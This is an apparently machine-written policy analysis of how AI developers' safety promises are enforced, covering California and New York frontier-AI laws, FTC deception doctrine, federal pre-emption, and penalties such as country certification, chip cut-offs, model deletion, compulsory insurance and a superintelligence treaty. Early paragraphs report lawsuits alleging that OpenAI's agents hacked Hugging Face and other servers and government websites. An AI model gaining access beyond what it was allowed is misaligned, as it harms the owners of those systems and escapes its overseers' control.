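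A maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation can still add up to a large sum, because California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication separately. In 2022 an appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 400,000 people and counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. It is unclear whether a court would count violations this way for a statement about test environments, since probably few ChatGPT users read it.

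Florida sued OpenAI under the state's law against deceptive trade practices, and also for negligence and fraud, among other claims, according to PPC Land (2026). On 28 September, Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary emergency order to block OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier cited cases in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies' servers and got into government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge, according to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026). The order would take effect before any trial on whether OpenAI had deceived anyone.

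LASST doesn't need to show that OpenAI broke a promise, but it does have to prove that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the access to Hugging Face's computers. A California law in force since January bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI acted autonomously, but LASST still has to show what people at OpenAI knew. It alleges actual knowledge or "willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

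LASST must also have suffered an injury itself, since Hugging Face has not sued. LASST says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the incident instead of doing other work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). That may be enough, because in 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer on the grounds that the association had diverted staff time to a problem the insurer allegedly caused. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

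The four non-profits are bringing the most ambitious case. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they want a judge to treat developing superintelligence, and using AI to improve AI, as unlawful business practices. A judge may well conclude that legislators should decide whether to prohibit these activities.

### When a broken promise is deception

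Under a policy it adopted in 1983, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has to show three things to prove that a company deceived consumers:

1. The company said, did or left out something that was likely to mislead people.
2. Consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers bought or did.

It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

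A safety promise can fail at each step of the FTC's test for deception. If a developer promised to "prioritise safety", reasonable consumers would probably not take that to mean anything specific. A promise to test every model in a sealed environment is specific enough, but the FTC would also have to show that it was material, meaning that it mattered to people choosing a chatbot. The FTC usually presumes that a company's express claims are material, but a developer could argue that someone who wanted help with a spreadsheet did not consider how it tested its models.

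A company also takes much less legal risk by changing a promise openly than by breaking it. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it published the new policy and its reasons, so customers who signed up afterwards could hardly say it had misled them about pausing. A company that stops following a policy but leaves it on its website is easier to accuse of misleading customers, and the FTC has brought many such cases over privacy policies.

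The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It first gets an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook came under such an order in 2012, when it settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for allegedly violating the order. The order had made promises that carried no stated penalty into legal duties backed by very large fines, but Facebook's penalty came only after seven years and a second round of alleged misconduct.

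In 2026 the FTC began investigating AI developers. The agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force it to change its models.

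A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not accused either company of deception. But its investigation has already legally required developers to answer questions about safety, which the White House accord did not do.

### The incentive to promise less

If a company can be punished only for breaking its own promises, it can avoid punishment by promising less. Under such a rule, a developer that promised eight weeks of outside testing and did six could be punished, but a rival that promised nothing and did no testing could not.

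Deception law does little to stop a company from avoiding liability by making no safety claims, although the company can still be liable for leaving out a fact that makes another statement misleading. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly solve this problem by requiring large developers to have frameworks that address catastrophic risk. SB 53 also requires a developer to give a public reason when it weakens its framework. But neither law sets a minimum standard for what a framework must promise, so a developer could set a threshold that no model would reach for years and avoid penalties by following its framework. New York's Department of Financial Services might be able to limit this through its rules.

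The low caps on penalties also weaken the incentive to delete promises. A developer risks little by leaving an ambitious promise in its framework if breaking it costs at most $1 million. Raising the cap to $1 billion without setting minimum standards would deter more breaches, but it would also give company lawyers a strong reason to delete every promise the law didn't require.

Developers can also put their legal and voluntary promises in separate documents, as Anthropic does with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The duty to follow a framework then covers only the legal document. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk anywhere, which makes the ban important even though its penalty is small.

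Lawsuits can discourage candour in a similar way. LASST took much of its account from OpenAI's own technical report. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the four non-profits quote executives' warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe. California's decision to keep incident reports confidential therefore makes some sense, because a company may report more if its rivals and critics can't read what it submits. But outsiders then have to trust the state to act on what it learns.

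Legal claims that don't depend on a promise avoid much of this problem. For example, a company can't avoid liability under a hacking law by publishing a shorter safety framework.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. In 2025 Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the House of Representatives passed it as part of a budget bill. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to congressional leaders opposing it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. An attempt to add pre-emption to that year's defence bill also failed.

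President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", to avoid having "50 discordant State ones" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. But by mid-November Congress had not regulated AI, so there was no national standard to replace the state laws.

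Companies can also challenge state laws in court. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal appeals court paused Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nudes while Elon Musk's xAI appeals.

Opponents of state laws argue both that developers would have to obey fifty different sets of rules and that they could choose the most lenient state. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a developer that must obey every state's law gains little by moving. The first argument fits the frontier laws better. The RAISE Act covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a developer that moved from New York to Texas would still be covered if New Yorkers used its models. SB 53 has no exemption for developers based outside California either.

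That burden is modest so far, because New York copied most of California's law. A developer can probably write one framework for both states and follow the shorter of the two deadlines for reporting incidents. The burden would grow if other states adopted conflicting rules, such as by requiring different tests of the same model.

States can still weaken their laws to match one another even if no company moves. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, which brought them close to California's. Hochul said the original law was too vague, but clarifying a law doesn't require cutting its fines. The cut may have been a concession to developers, or New York may have accepted it to have the same rules as California.

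A federal law would remove these differences, but its effect on broken promises would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress set strict national duties, developers would gain nothing by choosing among states. If it only cancelled the state laws, large developers would no longer have a legal duty to follow their own frameworks, and the FTC would have to show that breaking a framework had deceived consumers.

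## Proposed penalties that would follow a developer across borders

California's $1 million cap is too low to deter a large developer, and the EU's much larger fines matter mainly to companies that want to sell in Europe. Several proposals would use other penalties, most of which have rarely or never been tried on an AI developer. Each penalty has to outweigh the gain from a breach, work wherever the developer is based, and rely only on people who are likely to cooperate.

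| Penalty | Large enough? | Works wherever the developer sits? | Who must cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade ban on AI from uncertified countries | Yes, if members buy most of the developer's output | Yes, unless non-members can supply its chips and customers | The largest markets and the chip-making countries |
| Loss of chips or cloud services | Yes, though the loss of chips takes time to hurt | Mostly, while few countries make advanced chips | Chip makers, cloud providers and their governments |
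| Deletion of a model | Often | Only where a court can reach the company or its computers | The developer, or whoever hosts the model |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Up to the insured sum, plus any assets a court can seize | Yes, if insurance is a condition of sale | Courts and insurers |
| Sanctions and disruption under a treaty | Yes | Yes, except perhaps in a great power | The United States and China |

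### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the policing of companies to national regulators. The scheme has five steps, the last of them optional:

1. Members agree on minimum standards. A country might have to license every model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations (a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk), the companies that train such models, and every data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
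2. The organisation checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Members refuse imports of any product whose supply chain includes AI from an uncertified country.
4. Members stop exporting AI chips and other inputs to uncertified countries.
5. A country has to write both trade bans into its own law before it can be certified.

Aviation already works similarly. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines but does not impose penalties. If a country's oversight falls short, the American aviation regulator can ban all of that country's airlines from the United States. China and the EU have related policies.

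A country loses trade when it punishes an outsider, so each member of an international agreement would prefer the others to do it. The fifth step addresses this common weakness by withdrawing the certificate of any member that keeps trading with outsiders. However, a strict agreement is harder to start, and Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few large markets could lead others to leave in turn.

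Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual sales moves to a country with no AI law to escape testing rules that cost it $1 billion a year. (All the numbers are invented.) The new country has no certificate, so member countries ban the developer's models and any product built on them. If members had bought 80% of its output, it loses $16 billion in annual sales. At a 15% margin, that is $2.4 billion in profit, more than the $1 billion it saves on testing. Chip makers in member countries also stop supplying it, and data centres there are barred from renting computers to an unlicensed company. It keeps any chips it took along. But if its rivals start with the same computing power and double it every year while the developer adds none, after three years it has an eighth of theirs.

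If only the EU and Britain had joined, and they bought a quarter of the developer's output, it would lose $750 million in profit, which is less than it would save by moving. It could also keep buying American chips. Certification therefore works only if both the big customers and the chip-making countries join.

The import ban would be hard to police because port officials can't check which model wrote the code inside an accounting program the way they can check a ship's flag. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods, but they point to methods for tracing digital products through a supply chain, like the audits that follow certified timber from forest to shop. A company that wanted to hide a banned model would presumably try to get around these methods.

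Certification also penalises countries, so careful developers in an uncertified country lose their foreign customers just as careless ones do. They may then lobby for better laws at home. If a developer in a certified country breaks a safety promise, it faces only whatever penalty its own government provides. The scheme mainly keeps developers from escaping penalties, so it still depends on countries having adequate penalties of their own.

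### Losing chips and cloud services

A government can also cut off a single company, as the United States did to a foreign company that had broken a promise. In 2017 ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, admitted illegally shipping American technology to Iran. It promised to discipline the employees responsible, but paid them full bonuses and misled the US government about it. In April 2018 the government imposed a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE. Just over three weeks later, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

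The ban was severe enough to destroy ZTE, and the company's location in China did not protect it. But President Trump soon offered to help the company after an appeal from China's president. ZTE paid a $1 billion penalty, placed another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board, and the US government lifted the ban in July. A penalty this severe is hard to keep in place when the company's home government has something to offer in return.

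Losing access to rented computers would be the first penalty to hurt a developer that moved abroad. A cloud provider can close an account in a day, leaving a developer that serves its customers from those machines with nothing to sell. Losing chip supplies would hurt more slowly, because the developer's existing chips would keep working.

Both penalties depend on suppliers knowing who their customers are. Under an American export rule from early 2025, since withdrawn, a company in a partly restricted country could import up to 1,700 advanced chips a year without a licence, with no limit for the country as a whole. rebuilding.tech, which published a proposal for tightening the rule, pointed out that a smuggler could set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars. At 1,700 chips each, 59 shell companies could have imported about 100,000 chips a year, worth some $2.5 billion. Trager and colleagues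 propose making such purchases harder to hide by requiring large data centres to account for all the advanced chips they buy and to report customers that train frontier models.

An article in Tech Policy Press argues that sweeping export controls may themselves cause jurisdictional arbitrage, weaken companies' incentives to comply, and make it harder to see where models go. This is a good argument against restricting whole regions in advance. It applies less to a ban on one developer after a proven breach, because every other company can keep its access by honoring its commitments.

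### Deleting the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy software built with improperly obtained data. The first well-known order of this kind for an AI product came in 2021, against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had misled customers about its use of facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC required it to delete the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with them. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete algorithms built on children's data in 2022, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement over facial recognition in 2023.

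For such an order, the agency first shows that the company collected or used the data unlawfully. The order then identifies the data and whatever the company derived from it, and the company destroys both and confirms that it has done so. A company that lies about the destruction risks further penalties for violating the order.

Deletion suits broken promises about training data, such as a promise to obey robots.txt. Suppose a developer saves $250 million in licence fees by training on pages whose owners had refused, and retraining the model without them would cost $1 billion. Under the deterrence formula, a chance of deletion above 25% makes the breach unprofitable, even if the developer loses no sales while it retrains. Deletion suits other safety promises less well, since the obvious remedy for a skipped test, for example, is to make the developer run it.

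The companies in the FTC's cases had fairly small models. A frontier developer would probably have to discard a whole model, because removing only the forbidden data is very hard. A court might find that disproportionate if the forbidden pages made up a thousandth of the training data. Developers could reasonably expect to settle for money instead, which lowers the chance of deletion and so the expected penalty.

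Deletion also works poorly across borders. American law lets the FTC act against foreign companies whose deception harms Americans, but if the developer and its computers are in an uncooperative country, no American official can check that the weights are gone. Copying a model takes little time, so a developer can destroy one copy in front of witnesses and keep another. If it has published the weights, deletion achieves almost nothing. The FTC could stop American companies from hosting or selling the model, but that penalty would be a loss of market access rather than deletion.

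### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

People injured by an AI system can usually win damages only by proving that the developer was careless or the product was defective. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability, under which the developer of a dangerous system pays for the harm it causes even if the developer took reasonable care. This gives the developer a reason to find precautions that no regulator has thought of.

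Ordinary damages give a developer little financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. If a model causes $10 trillion of harm, the developer goes bankrupt after paying a small part of it, and there may be no courts left to award damages. Weil proposes adding punitive damages in cases where a system did limited harm but could have done much more.

Suppose a design flaw has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which makes the expected harm $100 million. The same flaw has a 20% chance of causing a minor accident that does $5 million of damage. If courts add $500 million in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happens, the developer expects to pay 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, in punitive damages. It therefore has a reason to spend up to that amount on removing the catastrophic risk.

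That award is 100 times the actual damage, but in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the damage would be constitutional. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation and perhaps a different ruling from the Court. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and after hearing rival experts it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

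A judgment against a developer that has moved is worth little if all its assets are abroad. In the 1990s the highest courts of Germany and Japan refused to enforce American awards of punitive damages, so even friendly countries might not help collect such awards. Compulsory insurance avoids much of this problem because the victim can collect from an insurer at home. Weil would require more coverage for more dangerous systems.

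An insurance rule can reach foreign companies, as it does in shipping. Under a 1992 treaty on oil pollution, member countries must ensure that large tankers using their ports are insured, even if the tankers fly the flag of a country outside the treaty. A government could likewise bar any AI model whose developer had no approved insurance policy. A developer that had moved to avoid tests would then have to satisfy an insurer, which might demand the same tests.

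Insurers may be unwilling to cover AI catastrophes, because they have no record of past ones to calculate premiums from and their own funds are limited. For nuclear power, the United States requires each plant to carry about $500 million of insurance and makes all reactor operators share the cost of a larger accident, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Sharing costs gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, which may have contributed to the industry's unusually strict self-regulation. A similar pool for frontier developers would contain far fewer companies, so one bankruptcy would remove a large share of its funds.

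### A treaty against building superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most severe consequences. It is a draft treaty by staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence built with present methods likely to cause human extinction. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times the upper limit.

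The United States and China would lead the coalition and check each other's compliance. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

If a developer moved to a country outside the treaty and began a prohibited run, members would already be withholding chips and chip-making equipment from that country. They would then use diplomacy and economic sanctions against it. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against violations of arms control agreements. In the nuclear case, states have resorted to sabotage and air strikes.

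These measures are meant to stop the project, so it matters little whether they outweigh what the developer hoped to gain. Threats to use them would be most credible against a small country. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could start a war, so that state's government may doubt that anyone would do it.

The limits would also have to tighten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. If the right limit were 16 chips one year, it would be five the next and two the year after. They therefore want to restrict research as well as chips. Governments would find the research restrictions the hardest part of the plan to enforce, since a few researchers can work on an algorithm without a data centre.

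Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose starting with transparency measures. They argue for global enforcement on the grounds that an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They expect that if China joined but nobody enforced the treaty elsewhere, the next country would catch up in perhaps two years.

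### What developers and others asked for in 2026

The proposals that politicians were discussing in 2026 were much milder. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The table compares five fuller proposals.

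| Proposal | What it would require | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's federal blueprint, 2 June | Government evaluation before release, yearly audits, incident reports | "Enforceable consequences", with no type or amount |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Tests, outside evaluators, a security programme, incident reports | Fines that scale with worldwide revenue and rise with repetition, and possible bans on deployment |
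| Amodei's legislative principles, 30 November | Risk assessments, audits, evaluators inside companies, limits on the pace of development | None among the five principles |
| Britain's Manchester Compact, 30 November | Human control, incident reports, independent checks | None in the published outline |
| Bill Gates's letter to Congress, 4 December | Safety tests, government oversight, incident reports | Enforcement powers, but no fine in news summaries |

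Khan (2026) reviews OpenAI's blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, government evaluators could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. If they missed their deadline, even because they lacked staff, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. The blueprint also calls for liability for severe harms but does not specify what a victim would have to prove.

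OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws before the federal evaluation methods exist, which would leave neither in place for a time.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would let a federal agency seek fines from developers that skip required evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or fail to report an incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls for fines tied to worldwide revenue. Neither document gives a percentage, so it is impossible to tell whether the fines would deter violations. A fine of 0.01%, for example, would cost a company with annual revenue of $68 billion only $6.8 million.

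Anthropic's list of failures that lead to a fine also omits breaking a safety framework, even though developers would have to follow theirs. A developer that falsely certified compliance would clearly risk a fine, but one that admitted breaking its framework might not be fined. California already penalises developers for breaking their frameworks.

These fines, like the EU's, wouldn't shrink if a developer moved its headquarters, though an American agency could collect them only if the developer had assets or sales in the United States. A ban on deployment would affect any developer that wanted American customers. Anthropic suggests, as one option for limiting the agency's discretion, requiring it to go to court for such remedies, with temporary measures allowed in an emergency.

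Amodei's November principles would affect the speed of development more directly, by limiting how far AI may take over the work of improving itself. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Congress may be more receptive from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders support a bill on AI risks but may face resistance from the White House.

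Gates's *My open letter to Congress about AI* suggests seven steps for the new Congress. Marsano's *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (2026) lists them, and only one concerns regulating powerful models. The Chinese news site ifeng, citing Axios, adds that Gates would require companies to submit safety results to the government before releasing their most capable models, and restrict the release of very powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards.

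Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to win support for the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, and EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes the proposed checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law. The G20 works by consensus and can't fine anyone, so its members would have to enforce the compact. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

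### Arbitrage, fragmentation and clubs

Each government could also apply its own penalties to any developer that sells to its citizens. Lancieri and colleagues argue that this creates a trade-off. If a government lets foreign companies follow only their home country's rules, developers can move to a country with lenient rules. If every government extends its own rules abroad, developers gain less by moving but face many conflicting rules. They may then build a separate product for each market or stop selling in smaller markets.

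If ten countries each impose different tests that cost a developer $50 million, selling in all ten costs it $500 million. If six of them agree on one set of tests and recognise one another's results, the total falls to $250 million, and the developer gains nothing by moving from one of the six to another. Countries with similar values and interests can agree on such tests more easily, so Lancieri and colleagues expect pressure for clubs of like-minded countries. Trager and colleagues add that a small group can start sooner and trust its members with technical secrets, though countries that had no say in the rules are less likely to respect them.

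Competition law provides a precedent. A single country can block a merger between two multinational companies, and the problems caused by conflicts over mergers led authorities to align their review procedures more closely. But Lancieri and colleagues note that this cooperation has weakened as governments have put their own industries first. For AI, they expect countries to insist on their own rules in the areas they care about most, such as data and computing power, and to cooperate selectively elsewhere. They also warn that companies could push governments to harmonise on weak rules. If a club of countries did this, it would end arbitrage among its members but would not make anyone safer.

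### Retaliation and trade law

A country that loses access to chips or markets can retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by businesses already on its lists. Within two weeks China announced much tighter controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons, and by mid-November both governments had suspended their measures. China had a product that the United States could not easily replace. The small country in the earlier example would have no such product, so these penalties are most dependable against the weakest havens.

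Trade law is less of an obstacle to banning AI from uncertified countries than it may seem. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid countries to treat similar products differently based on their origin, as such a ban would, but they allow exceptions for national security, public morals and the protection of life. The United States lost to Antigua over online gambling because it tolerated at home what it prohibited from abroad, so a certification scheme would be easier to defend if members held their own developers to the same standard. The organisation's appeals body stopped functioning in December 2019, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling by appealing. This makes both the scheme and unlawful retaliation against it harder to challenge.

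### Who gains from the penalties

Large developers might welcome some of these rules because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them. Khan compares OpenAI's proposed audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to become a frontier developer. Compulsory insurance could be worse for start-ups, since insurers may refuse to cover a company with no track record, however much it offers to pay.

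Anthropic would exempt developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI, unless they spend over $1 billion a year on research and development. This protects most start-ups, but if training a dangerous model becomes cheap, an exempt developer could train one. The worry that rules would entrench large developers is weaker for models at today's frontier, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can probably pay for an audit.

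If a club's members slow their own developers, a country outside the club could also gain jobs and taxes by offering those developers lenient rules, as Antigua did for gambling companies. Trager and colleagues propose cutting the whole country off from AI trade to make this unprofitable. That would deter Singapore, which sells services to the world and imports its chips, but would do less to deter China, which has an enormous home market and makes some of its own chips.

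The United States would be the hardest country to replace. Lancieri and colleagues observe that its deregulation in 2025 may have encouraged companies to move there, so the lenient jurisdiction need not be a small country. A club without the United States would have to give up the leading American models to punish their developers. It could restrict those developers' access to chips only if Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones, was willing to defy the United States, its main military protector.
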